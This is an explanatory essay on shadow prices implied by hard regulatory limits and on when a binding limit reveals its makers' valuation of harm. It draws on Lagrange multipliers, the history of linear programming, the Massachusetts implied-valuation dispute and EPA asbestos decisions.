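# Shadow prices implied by hard limits, and when fixing a limit amounts to fixing a valuation

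## Hard limits, marginal costs and shadow prices

A hard limit is a level of harm or risk that a decision may not exceed, however large the benefit. Regulators and governments often set hard limits, such as a maximum concentration of lead in drinking water, a maximum yearly probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant, or a maximum rise in global temperature. A "ceiling" is a hard limit on the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period.

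Meeting a limit costs money, and each further step of tightening usually costs more than the one before. Economists call the cost of the last small step the limit's shadow price. Many people go further and infer from it how much the rule-makers value what the limit protects. If a safety rule makes a company spend $10 million for each death that the last bit of safety prevents, they conclude that the rule-makers must value a life at about $10 million, whether or not the rule-makers ever said so.

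Moving from a limit's cost to what its makers think the harm is worth requires additional premises. We start with the cost, which is mostly a matter of calculus.

### Weighing a harm and capping it

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. *Carbon pricing and the Paris Agreement* (Fankhauser, 2017) describes two ways to work out what price to put on a tonne of carbon dioxide.

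The first is cost-benefit analysis, which means choosing the level of harm by weighing the cost of control against the value of the harm avoided. The analyst estimates, in money, the damage that one more tonne of emissions does for as long as it stays in the air. This is the social cost of carbon. Emissions should then fall until cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the damage it prevents. The calculation gives the right amount of warming, so nobody has to set a temperature in advance.

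In cost-effectiveness analysis, the analyst instead takes the limit as given and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. The carbon price is the shadow price of the limit, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to meet it. The calculation uses no estimate of climate damage.

Both methods work at the margin, meaning they consider one further small unit. The marginal cost of control is the cost of reducing the harm by one such unit, and it can differ greatly from the average cost. Insulating a draughty building may cut emissions at almost no cost, while cutting the last tonnes from a cement works may be very expensive, and the cost of those last tonnes sets the shadow price.

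The two prices depend on different things. Fankhauser observes that estimates of the social cost are most sensitive to ethics and climate science: how much weight to give the future, how strongly the climate responds, and how steeply damage rises. The shadow price depends mainly on economics and engineering, such as what low-carbon technology costs and how fast it gets cheaper. It also differs between countries with stricter and looser limits, although a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The shadow price is clearly a measure of cost, since it changes with the price of turbines but not with revised estimates of flood damage.

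Fankhauser still prefers the shadow price. He argues that the credible range for the social cost of carbon is so wide that it includes every politically feasible carbon price. He also argues that how much warming is dangerous is a policy judgement, which governments made in Paris with the science available to them. On this view, the analyst need not repeat the weighing that governments have already done.

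Analysts usually value reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the money people or governments give up for a small reduction in that risk, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure is a rate for trading money against small risks, and it doesn't imply that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

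A valuation is what a decision-maker would give up to avoid a harm, and a marginal valuation is how much they would give up per unit to avoid slightly more of it. The value of a statistical life is a marginal valuation, measured in dollars per death prevented. The shadow price of a safety limit has the same units, so it is tempting to compare the two or substitute one for the other.

### Deriving the shadow price

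Let h be the amount of harm in a year, and let C(h) be the least that it costs, per year, to hold harm down to h. C falls as h rises, since a more permissive standard is a cheaper one. With no limit in force the decision-maker would let harm rise to some level h₀, where relaxing further saves nothing. Now impose a limit L:

minimise C(h) subject to h ≤ L.

The standard technique, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, swaps the limit for a charge. Write the Lagrangian as

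F(h, λ) = C(h) + λ(h − L), with λ ≥ 0.

The decision-maker pays for control and also pays λ for every unit of harm above L (or receives λ for every unit below it). The task is to find the charge at which someone who faced only the charge, and no limit, would stop exactly at L. At the lowest point of F the slope with respect to h is zero, so

C′(h) + λ = 0, and at h = L this gives λ = −C′(L).

C slopes downwards, so λ is positive. If L rises by a small amount ΔL, the least cost falls by about λ × ΔL. λ is therefore also the saving per unit from slightly relaxing the limit, which is how economists define the shadow price of a binding limit. Koopmans (1975), in his Nobel lecture *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, defines the price of a scarce good in the same way, as the first derivative of the negative of the minimum cost with respect to the amount available.

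The formula λ = −C′(L) holds only when the limit is binding, meaning that it changes what people do because without it they would accept more harm. Suppose instead that L is above h₀. Harm then stays at h₀, relaxing the limit saves nobody anything, and λ is zero. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour has no shadow price in a traffic jam. A single equation covers both cases:

λ(L − h) = 0.

Either harm is right at the limit or the shadow price is zero, a condition called complementary slackness. In Koopmans's version for goods, a good's price is zero whenever people use less of it than is available.

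Since C is measured in money per year and h in harm per year, λ is measured in money per unit of harm. For a warming limit, that is money per degree, which analysts convert into money per tonne of emissions by working out how much warming a tonne causes.

The word "least" in the definition of C(h) matters because a real plant can become safer in many ways, such as valves, training and thicker walls, and some combinations cost more than others. Suppose the last dollars spent on valves prevent deaths at $20 million each, while more training would prevent them at $5 million each. The manager could then move money from valves to training, keep the same level of risk and spend less overall. The plant meets the limit at least cost only when every measure in use has the same marginal cost per unit of harm prevented, and that shared marginal cost is λ. If the marginal costs differ, the plant is wasting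 money and its spending implies a range of prices instead of a single one.

A shadow price also depends on what exactly the imagined relaxation changes. *Shadow Prices and Optimal Cost in Economic Applications* (Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner, 2022) uses a small model of a warehouse where flies breed on untreated apples. The manager chooses how much pesticide to apply and how many apples to carry over to a second period. At the best choice, getting rid of one more unit of flies costs $1.00. Dividing the shadow price on the equation for flies by the shadow price on the equation for consumption should give the same figure, but it gave $0.79. Rewriting the equations in mathematically equivalent ways gave $0.77, $1.03 and $1.00.

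The paper concludes that such ratios are arbitrary and of no use in applications. That seems too strong. In the version that gives $1.00, an extra fly in the first period damages the apples sold then and reduces the stock carried over, which leaves later flies less to breed on. The other three versions have the same solution, but their equations leave out one or more of those later effects when someone adds a fly from outside. Each number correctly measures a slightly different set of effects. This confusion is much less likely when the limit is on the harm itself and C(h) is the full least cost of meeting it, but for any published shadow price it is still worth checking which quantity the analyst changed and which effects of that change the model included.

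### A plant with a ceiling

In an invented example, a plant can suffer a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Holding the yearly probability of the disaster at p costs $100/p a year, so halving the probability always doubles the cost.

A regulator sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant spends 100 ÷ 0.0001, or $1 million a year. The slope of 100/p is −100/p², so the shadow price is

λ = 100/L² = 100 ÷ 0.00000001 = $10 billion per disaster.

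Dividing by 1,000 deaths gives $10 million per life.

A plant with a safety budget of $1 million can face a price of $10 billion per disaster because the price is the rate at which safety spending trades against risk, and nobody pays the full sum. Suppose the regulator relaxes the ceiling on the probability of disaster by 1%, from 0.0001 to 0.000101. The safety bill falls from $1,000,000 to about $990,100, a saving of some $9,900 a year, and the probability of disaster rises by one in a million. Dividing the saving by the added probability gives $9.9 billion per disaster, and smaller steps bring the ratio closer to $10 billion.

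Other ceilings give very different prices:

| Ceiling (per year) | Safety cost (per year) | Shadow price per disaster | Shadow price per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

Tightening the ceiling tenfold multiplies the cost by ten and the shadow price by a hundred. The hundredfold increase is specific to this cost curve, but whenever the marginal cost of control rises steeply, ceilings that sound similar, such as "one in ten thousand" and "one in a hundred thousand", can have very different shadow prices.

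The thousand deaths affect only the last column, because the derivation of the shadow price doesn't depend on how bad the disaster is. If the same disaster killed ten people, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would still cost $1 million a year and have a shadow price of $10 billion per disaster, but the price per life would be $1 billion.

The example also illustrates complementary slackness. Suppose the plant's insurer already requires a risk of no more than 1 in 20,000. The regulator's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 then has no effect, so its shadow price is zero, even though 100/L² still equals $10 billion at that ceiling. The insurer's limit binds instead, at a shadow price of $40 billion per disaster.

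The calculation also runs backwards. Take a planner with no ceiling who has a valuation, V dollars for each disaster avoided, and who minimises the safety bill plus the expected loss:

100/p + V × p.

Setting the slope to zero gives V = 100/p², or p = √(100/V). If she values avoiding a disaster at $10 billion, she chooses a probability of 1 in 10,000, where she spends $1 million a year on safety and bears an expected loss that she also counts as $1 million. Her plant looks exactly like the regulated one, so an inspector could not tell from the equipment which operator used a valuation and which followed a rule.

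Because of the square root, a planner who is unsure of V by a factor of four is unsure of her choice of p by only a factor of two. Working back from p to V increases the uncertainty, since a factor of two in the ceiling becomes a factor of four in the valuation.

### Where the idea came from

Leonid Kantorovich, the first person to work out such prices systematically, found them in a plan that contained no prices. In 1937, when he was a young mathematician in Leningrad, the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked him how to divide the time of eight peeling machines among five kinds of wood to get the most peeled wood in fixed proportions. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, reduces the problem to two machines and two woods. In a given time, the first machine can peel 10 units of either wood, and the second can peel 20 units of the first wood or 40 of the second. The plan calls for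 equal amounts of the two woods.

The best possible output is 20 units of each. The first machine peels only the first wood, and the second machine divides its time equally between the two. Under this plan, one more unit of the first wood means two fewer of the second, since that is the rate at which the second machine can switch. So the plan implies a price ratio of two to one, though nobody used prices to make it. A manager who ran each machine to earn as much as possible at those prices would have no reason to depart from the plan.

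A planner who wanted twice as much of the first wood as of the second would get 24 units of the first and 12 of the second, at the same price ratio. The ratio doesn't change with her target because, over that range, it reflects what the second machine can do. At other points, a plan does not determine a single price ratio. With a target of one unit of the first wood to four of the second, the best output is 10 and 40, which is at a corner of what the machines can produce. Gardner points out that any price ratio between one and two will then support the plan.

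Kantorovich called these numbers "resolving multipliers" in his 1939 booklet, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, and proved in an appendix that they exist. He later renamed them "objectively determined valuations", mainly for political reasons, according to Gardner. "Objectively determined" fended off the charge that he was importing the subjective theory of value from bourgeois economics, and "valuations" distinguished the numbers from the values in Marx's theory. The new name was also fairly exact, since no one needs to hold these valuations. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) explained that the problem itself determines them, and that they show the rates at which goods and factors can replace one another near the optimum.

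He later found multipliers for land, water and forests, which Soviet planners had treated as free. Gardner concludes more generally that an optimal plan is inseparable from its prices, and that a suboptimal plan has no such prices.

According to Koopmans, Western economists did not learn of the 1939 work until the late 1950s or early 1960s. In the meantime, they worked out much of it themselves. Koopmans wrote a memorandum in 1942 on how best to route shipments, and George Dantzig and his colleagues developed linear programming, the general method for problems whose costs and limits are all linear, at first to solve scheduling problems for the United States Air Force.

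Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951), extended the theory to curved costs and upper limits. They interpreted the multipliers as prices, and one of their conditions, complementary slackness, requires that a resource that is not fully used have a price of zero. For smooth functions, the conditions are necessary at an optimum except in certain cases, such as when the set of permitted choices ends in a sharp cusp, where suitable multipliers may not exist. The conditions are also sufficient when the functions curve the right way, which for a limit on harm means that each further reduction costs at least as much as the one before. William Karush had proved the same result in a 1939 master's thesis (Cottle 2012), and mathematicians now add his name to the theorem.

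Planners soon saw a use for such prices beyond computation. A contribution to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* recommends using them to test targets, since they show "the marginal cost of achieving each target" and so inform a still-open debate among officials about whether the targets are sensible. In a discussion at the Academy, the example was a road whose designers might need a shadow price for the lives that a higher construction standard would save. An economist named Schneider, who had understood shadow prices as internal prices for deliveries between firms, would accept the term if it meant the additional cost. Koopmans strongly favored using it, but warned that the underlying theory covers few conditions.

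The last result came from military operations research, where Everett (1963) showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that the multipliers can be used without calculus. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, state his main theorem compactly. Let f(x) be the payoff from a choice x, let g(x) be the amount of some resource it uses, and let u be any nonnegative price. If x° maximizes f(x) − u × g(x), then x° also gives the highest payoff among all choices that use no more of the resource than x° does. The same holds with several resources and a price for each.

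The plant example illustrates the proof. Suppose the planner with valuation V has chosen a design with risk p° because it has the lowest total of safety bill plus V × p. If another design were cheaper and no riskier, its safety bill would be lower and its V × p would be no higher, so its total would be lower and she would have chosen it instead. Her design is therefore the cheapest one that keeps the risk at or below p°. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the cost curve, and it holds even if the planner has only five designs to choose from.

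So whatever a planner chooses using a price, or multiplier, is also the solution to some problem with a limit. Everett claimed no more than this, and did not guarantee that some multiplier would lead to the limit the planner started with. Brooks and Geoffrion add that for many practical problems no such multiplier exists.

### Marginal price and total value

Shadow prices come in convenient units, such as dollars per life or dollars per tonne, so people tend to multiply them by a large number of lives or tonnes and treat the product as a total. In the plant example, that product can be ten times too high or ten times too low.

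Lowering the risk ceiling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 prevents 0.9 deaths a year on average and adds $900,000 to the safety bill, so the average cost is $1 million per life. Multiplying the 0.9 deaths by the shadow price at the new ceiling, $10 million, gives $9 million, ten times what the plant actually spends on the change. Lowering the ceiling again, to 1 in 100,000, prevents a further 0.09 deaths a year. At $10 million per life this would cost $900,000, but it actually costs $9 million.

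The shadow price is the slope of the cost curve at one point, and the slope changes along the curve. The total cost of moving from one point to another is the sum of the slopes along the whole path, which equals the difference between the two safety bills. Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner (2020), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, make the corresponding point about climate policy. If a government applies the marginal cost of abatement uniformly to a large quantity of abatement, it creates a surplus that does not match the model's own total abatement cost, because most of the tonnes were cheaper to cut than the last one.

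The multiplication could in principle be right on the value side. A planner might value preventing each expected death at $10 million, whether the risk is high or low. For her, reducing the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is worth $9 million a year and costs $900,000. She stops there only because any further reduction would cost more than it is worth to her. The reductions made before reaching a limit can therefore produce a large surplus, even if marginal cost equals marginal value at the limit itself.

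But the slope of a cost curve at a single point is no evidence that the planner's valuation is constant, and often it would not be. Most people who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and few would accept certain death in exchange for $10 million. The plant's $10 billion per disaster is likewise a rate for changes of about one in a million in a yearly probability, not an estimate of what it would be worth to stop a disaster that was sure to happen tomorrow. The tenth of a degree of warming just above 2°C may do far more damage than the tenth just above 1°C, so multiplying even an accurate marginal valuation at the limit by the number of degrees avoided would not reliably give the value of the whole limit.

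## The argument that a limit implies a valuation

In 1990 the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities wanted electric companies to take pollution into account when they chose between new sources of power. That required a dollar figure for the damage from each ton of each pollutant, but the department thought nobody could yet estimate the damage well enough. It instead used the cost of cutting a ton of pollution, which it called "a reasonable proxy for what society as a whole is willing to pay" to avoid the damage. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts what followed in *Massachusetts Electric Company vs. Department of Public Utilities* (1994).

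The method was called implied valuation. The reasoning, as Connors (1992) describes it in *Externality Valuation Versus Systemwide Analysis*, is that where the law already limits a pollutant, the marginal cost of meeting the limit shows how much society values avoiding another ton. The department settled on $1,500 per ton for sulfur dioxide, $6,500 for nitrogen oxides, $4,000 for suspended particulates and $22 for carbon dioxide. Companies added these sums to the bids they compared, so a cheap, dirty plant could lose to a cleaner one that charged more. Customers then paid the cleaner plant's higher price, but not the added sums.

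The state's Attorney General and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, supported the method. Most electric utilities and the US Department of Energy wanted direct estimates of damage. The court overturned the decision in 1994 because the legislature had never authorized the electricity rate regulator to weigh pollution's effects on society at large. It didn't rule on whether the inference from cost to value was sound.

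The European Commission (2005) made the same inference more cautiously in its ExternE project on the hidden costs of energy. It accepted that "under certain assumptions" the cost of meeting targets for acidification and global warming can supply shadow prices for pollutants. It classed this as valuation based on preferences revealed in political negotiations.

### Six premises

Take a limit L on the harm in a year, with shadow price λ. The argument needs six premises:

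1. The limit binds.
2. Its makers could have chosen another.
3. They knew roughly what it would cost at the margin.
4. They were willing to trade cost against harm at some rate.
5. They were one chooser with one valuation.
6. Costs and harms are smooth and convex. Neither jumps when the limit moves slightly, each further cut in harm costs at least as much as the last, and each further unit of harm does at least as much damage as the last.

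The conclusion is that the makers' marginal valuation at the limit, v, equals λ, because otherwise they would have set a different limit. If v were below λ, relaxing the limit by one small unit would have saved them more than the extra harm was worth to them, so they would have relaxed it. If v were above λ, tightening the limit would have been worth more to them than it cost, so they would have tightened it.

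The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Whether a limit binds is a factual question. Connors and his colleagues at MIT simulated 288 strategies for supplying New England with electricity over twenty years. Connors estimated from existing regulations that the region's plants could lawfully emit 7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in that time. In one scenario, with a very large conservation program, the cheapest strategy emitted only 4.95 million tons. A regional cap of 7 million tons would have had a shadow price of zero in that scenario, while Massachusetts was pricing the same pollutant at $1,500 a ton. This doesn't refute the $1,500 figure, because rules for individual plants can bind when a regional total does not, and Connors cautioned that nobody knew whether so much conservation was achievable at the assumed cost. The $22 figure for carbon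 dioxide is harder to defend as an implied valuation, because no American law limited carbon dioxide from power plants in 1990.

A climate model gives an example of a limit that could not have been tighter. Kellett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics*, added temperature limits to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. With the model's 2016 settings, the lowest limit they found it could meet was 2.36°C. A planner who trusted the model and chose 2.36°C would have revealed nothing about what she would pay for 2.3°C, because she would have believed that no amount of money could achieve it.

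The premise about knowledge concerns the cost the makers expected. At the plant in the previous section, safety costs $100/p a year and a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 has a shadow price of $10 billion per disaster. If the regulator thought safety cost only a quarter as much, she expected a shadow price of $2.5 billion, and her valuation would match that figure, not the $10 billion the engineers later found. Connors had a related worry about Massachusetts. Its rules left companies little choice in how to comply, so they could have spent well above the least cost of the same reduction.

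The argument assumes that one person chooses the limit, which fits poorly when a limit is negotiated. Suppose one commissioner values avoiding a disaster at $2.5 billion and so wants a ceiling of 1 in 5,000, while another values it at $40 billion and wants 1 in 20,000. If they compromise on 1 in 10,000, the shadow price is $10 billion, which is not the valuation of either commissioner.

### Choosing without a common scale

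Philosophers have mostly attacked the premise that the makers would trade cost against harm at some rate. Beckerman and Pasek (1997), in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, deny that choosing between options shows that they share a common measure. Someone can believe that Picasso was a better painter than Klee without having a scale that scores them both. People also choose between loyalty and justice, or between a landscape and a hospital, and an economist is not entitled to conclude from the choice that they were maximizing a single value. Beckerman and Pasek were writing about surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment, but the objection applies equally to inferring a value from a limit.

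The philosopher David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all situations where both are at stake.

The argument can survive much of this. It requires a rate of exchange only for small changes around one limit, so there need not be a general rate, and nobody has to have the rate in mind. If a committee judged a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 better than any slightly looser or tighter one, and knew what each would cost, it ranked those ceilings as someone with a valuation of $10 billion would, whatever reasons it gave.

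The argument weakens if the committee can't rank the possible limits. Its members may have thought that any ceiling between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 12,000 was as defensible as any other, and chosen 1 in 10,000 because it was a round number. Shadow prices over that range run from $6.4 billion to $14.4 billion per disaster, and the committee would have had no reason to favor $10 billion. The premise fails more completely if the committee would have refused any trade at all.

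Vatn (2000) objects on different grounds in *The Environment as a Commodity*, arguing that people who treat nature as a commodity misunderstand the ethical side of environmental choices. This is a reason against using prices to make such choices. It bears less directly on what a past choice reveals, though it gives a reason to doubt that the people who made the choice were thinking in terms of trade.

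### Opportunity cost and willingness to pay

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for two quantities. The opportunity cost of preventing a unit of harm is what people must give up elsewhere to prevent it, which depends on technology and resources. Willingness to pay is the most that a chooser would give up to prevent it, which depends on the chooser. A handbook from CE Delft (2021), a Dutch environmental consultancy, uses "shadow prices" for both, deriving them from abatement costs in one chapter and from damage costs in another. The German Environment Agency (UBA) still has to choose between the two, and its *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2026) discusses the choice at the start of its methods for greenhouse gases.

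A shopper who buys a loaf for $3 shows only that it was worth at least $3 to her. She might have paid $8. We learn more from the price about bakeries than about how much she valued the loaf. Connors made a similar complaint about implied valuation. Even if a limit did show what society was willing to pay, he argued, a planner seeking the lowest cost to society should ask for "the-least-that-must-be-paid". Regulators had long based electricity prices on the cost of supply, not on what customers would pay, to protect them from monopolies, and he saw no reason to drop that protection for pollution.

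The two readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose a binding cap covers all the sulfur dioxide in a region. A new plant that emits a ton then forces somebody else to cut a ton, at a cost of λ. Charging the plant λ is correct on the opportunity-cost reading, regardless of how anyone values the ton. Now suppose that each existing plant has its own limit but nothing caps the total. The new plant's ton adds to total emissions, and nobody has to offset it. The marginal cost of another plant's limit is then a reason to charge the new plant only if it measures what avoiding the ton is worth. Massachusetts applied its figures to plants that already complied with every environmental regulation, so for any pollutant without a cap on the total, it was relying on the willingness-to-pay reading.

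Mathematically, a Lagrange multiplier is consistent with either reading. In DICE, the social cost of carbon is the ratio of two multipliers, one for emissions and one for consumption. It counts as a valuation because Nordhaus put estimates of climate damage and a measure of welfare into the model. His choices affect the result. In the runs that Kellett and colleagues report, raising the discount rate on future welfare from 0.5% to 3% lowers the 2020 figure from $89 a tonne to $13. The multipliers in a cost-effectiveness analysis, by contrast, contain no estimate of damage.

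Some problems contain both a damage estimate and a limit. Suppose the owner of the plant would lose $4 billion in a disaster. With no ceiling, she would hold the risk to about 1 in 6,300. Under the regulator's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the last bit of safety costs her $10 billion per disaster prevented but also spares her the $4 billion loss. Relaxing the ceiling slightly would therefore save her a net $6 billion per additional expected disaster, which is the shadow price in a model of her business. An analyst who took $6 billion for the regulator's valuation would leave out the $4 billion of harm that the owner already counts.

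### What the two refusals show

The proof that v = λ has two parts, which require different premises. The first is that the makers would have relaxed the limit if v were below λ, and the second is that they would have tightened it if v were above λ.

Suppose the plant's owner asks the regulator for a slightly looser ceiling and shows her that it would save $10 billion per additional disaster. She has the power to agree but refuses. If she believes the figures, keeping the ceiling is worth at least $10 billion to her per disaster avoided. This holds even if no saving would persuade her, since she would then refuse this one too. But she may have refused partly for reasons other than the harm, such as protecting her reputation for firmness. The $10 billion is therefore a lower bound on the value she places on keeping the limit, but not always on the value she places on avoiding disasters.

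Failing to tighten a limit is much weaker evidence. The regulator may have lacked the authority to go further or the instruments to check compliance, or no one may have thought to propose it. Her decision shows that she values the reduction at no more than λ only if she considered a tighter ceiling and rejected it because of its cost. Without such a rejection, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with a valuation of $10 billion per disaster or of $1 trillion.

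Even when both refusals are on record, the options may have been far apart. Suppose the regulator considered only ceilings of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and chose the middle one. Her choice shows that she values avoiding a disaster at between $1 billion, the average cost per disaster avoided of the step she took, and $100 billion, the average cost of the step she declined. The shadow price of $10 billion lies inside that range, but her choice is just as consistent with a value of $3 billion or $50 billion.

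Connors's simulations allow the same calculation with more realistic numbers. Three of the strategies in the high-conservation scenario were:

| Strategy | Cost over 20 years | Sulfur dioxide over 20 years | Cost per ton avoided, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $206.12 billion | 4.95 million tons | |
| B | $207.14 billion | 3.42 million tons | $667 |
| C | $208.24 billion | 3.29 million tons | about $8,500 |

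A planner who chose B from these three would reveal a valuation between $667 and about $8,500 a ton. That range includes both the official $1,500 and $5,000. Connors compared C directly with A, got $1,281 a ton, and counted this as another reduction available for less than the official value. But nearly all of that reduction comes from the cheaper step from A to B. A planner who valued a ton at $1,500 would stop at B, because each additional ton reduced by going on to C would cost more than five times that much.

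### Does a hard limit assume infinite damage?

Critics of hard limits often reverse the inference, arguing that a limit is irrational because it treats the slightest excess as infinitely bad. Kellett and colleagues, citing Nordhaus, write that the purely economic case for a temperature limit is "somewhat unjustified" because the limit in effect implies an infinite cost of exceeding it. They add that the limit can also represent a tipping point beyond which damage rises dramatically.

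As a description of what the computer does, the claim about infinite cost is fair. The program rejects every path that goes over the limit, however much money it would save. But a finite penalty would lead to exactly the same choice. Replace the limit with a charge of k for each unit of harm above L, and nothing for harm below it:

minimise C(h) + k × max(0, h − L).

The decision-maker lets harm rise to L, because there is no charge below L and control costs fall as harm rises. Above L, each further unit of harm adds a charge of k and saves at most λ in control costs, because the savings shrink as the limit gets looser. If k is at least λ, exceeding L never reduces the total cost. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite charge reproduces the limit exactly.

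In the plant example, the threshold is $10 billion per disaster. At that rate, letting the yearly probability exceed the ceiling by one in a million costs the owner $10,000 a year in penalties and saves her about $9,900 on safety, so she stays at 1 in 10,000. She would also stay there at a rate of $1 trillion. At $2.5 billion, she would let the risk rise to 1 in 5,000, saving $500,000 a year on safety and paying $250,000 in penalties.

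The exact penalty can enforce the limit without being infinite because its slope jumps from zero to k at L. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess has no such jump. For a very small excess, the charge is almost nothing while the saving is still about λ per unit, so the decision-maker always goes a little over, and the excess disappears only as the penalty grows without bound. The belief that only an infinite penalty can enforce a limit may come from picturing a smooth penalty of this kind.

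By the same reasoning, if costs and damage are convex, L is the best choice under any view of damage in which one more unit of harm does damage worth no more than λ just below L and no less than λ just above it. If the damage curve is smooth, its slope is the same on both sides of L and so must equal λ, which is the conclusion of the six-premise argument. If the curve has a kink at L, the slope can jump from any value at or below λ to any value at or above it. For example, the slope could be $2 billion per disaster below the ceiling and $50 billion above it or, at the extreme, zero below and infinite above.

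A tipping point can also justify a hard limit when the damage is modest and finite. Suppose that crossing the ceiling by any amount costs the plant a fixed $1 million a year. The owner will never cross it, because her whole safety bill is $1 million and crossing can't save her more than that. But the sudden loss violates the smoothness assumption, so it doesn't fix a marginal valuation.

### If the costs had been different

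All the planners in the table below choose a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 when safety costs $100/p. They differ in what they would have chosen if the same safety had cost a quarter as much or four times as much.

| How the planner decides | Cost as it is | A quarter of the cost | Four times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values avoiding a disaster at $10 billion, whatever the risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
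| Counts no damage below the ceiling, and $10 billion per disaster above it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Counts $2 billion per disaster below the ceiling, and $50 billion above it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Counts infinite damage above the ceiling | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Picks whatever ceiling costs $1 million a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

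To test whether a limit reveals a valuation, it is useful to ask whether its makers would have chosen a different limit if the costs had been different. If they would have chosen the same number at any cost, the shadow price reflects only what safety costs.

But a limit that stays the same through one change in costs doesn't prove that its makers ignored cost. The planner who values the damage at $2 billion below the ceiling and $50 billion above it does weigh costs, and she would move the ceiling if they changed more than fivefold in either direction. Over the range in the table, she makes the same choices as someone who thinks the damage above the ceiling is infinite.

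A limit that moves with costs can also mislead, because it may not reflect any valuation of the harm. The planner with a fixed budget of $1 million responds to costs more strongly than anyone else in the table, but she has no valuation of disasters. She would pick the same ceiling if the disaster killed ten people instead of a thousand, whereas the planner who values each life at $10 million would then accept a risk of 1 in 1,000. It therefore helps to ask not only about costs but also whether the makers would have chosen a stricter limit if they had thought the harm was worse.

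Nobody can observe these alternatives directly, but records sometimes provide evidence about them. Minutes may list the stricter and looser options that the makers considered and why they rejected them. A regulator may revisit a limit after control becomes cheaper, or after new research raises the estimate of harm. For Massachusetts, the relevant evidence would have shown whether the people who wrote the sulfur limits would have made them stricter if removing sulfur had been cheaper. The $1,500 marginal cost could not show this, because it would have been the same whether or not they would have done so.

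## Valuations inferred from safety regulation

A single limit rarely shows what its makers would have done at a different cost, but a long series of decisions by one agency can show this. If officials adopt cheap safeguards and reject expensive ones, cost mattered to them, and the price at which they start rejecting safeguards is an estimate of their valuation. Economists have looked for such prices since the 1970s, mainly in the records of American regulators, who often had to estimate what each option would cost and how many deaths it would prevent.

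### From many choices to one price

McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, set out a general method for inferring a rule that an organization behaves as if it follows, based on the outcomes of its decisions. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choices among freeway routes. He tested what kind of cost-benefit calculation fitted those choices, how the division implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and how much political factors influenced it.

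*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) applies a similar approach to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its clearest case is asbestos. In 1985 the EPA announced plans to ban asbestos in 39 products, from brake linings to missile liners. It later banned asbestos in 27 of them and allowed it in the other 12. For 31 of the 39, the agency had estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases it would avoid.

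Let M be the cases avoided and C the cost in millions of dollars. The model assumes that the EPA bans a product when

aM + bC + u > 0.

Here a is the weight on cancer cases, b is the weight on cost (a negative number), and u is everything else, such as politics. Leaving u aside, the EPA bans a product whenever C/M is below −a/b, so −a/b is the most it will make people pay to avoid one case. The weights that best fit the decisions are a = 4.85 and b = −0.099, which give about $49 million per case in 1989 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval of $37 million to $61 million.

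A cruder check gives nearly the same answer. A cut-off anywhere between $45 million and $48 million per case matches the EPA's decision on 28 of the 31 products. The exceptions are asbestos packing, which the EPA allowed although a ban would have cost $43 million per case, and shingles and automatic transmission parts, which it banned at costs of $77 million and $500 million per case.

This is good evidence that the EPA traded cost against harm, a condition for inferring valuations from limits. Van Houtven and Cropper used the EPA's own estimates because the agency had those figures when it decided. They did this even where they doubted the estimates, as with the assumption that every substitute for asbestos was harmless.

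It is less clear whose valuation the $49 million was. Workers in risky jobs at the time accepted extra pay equivalent to about $5 million per death. The EPA's own analyses had used $1 million per life. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1988) cites a 1985 congressional hearing on the asbestos rules at which an EPA official called that number "in essence an arbitrary figure". The EPA's later choices implied a value some fifty times higher. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the ban, partly because it thought the EPA had given too little weight to cost.

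### Average and marginal cost per life

The cost per life saved is the extra cost of a policy divided by the number of deaths it prevents, both measured against some alternative. Vaupel (1981) computed it for 57 pairs of policies from 35 studies, after subtracting from the cost any benefits other than lives saved that the studies had estimated. Only the marginal cost per life saved can be a shadow price. Comparing a rule with a slightly weaker one gives approximately that cost, whereas comparing it with no rule gives an average.

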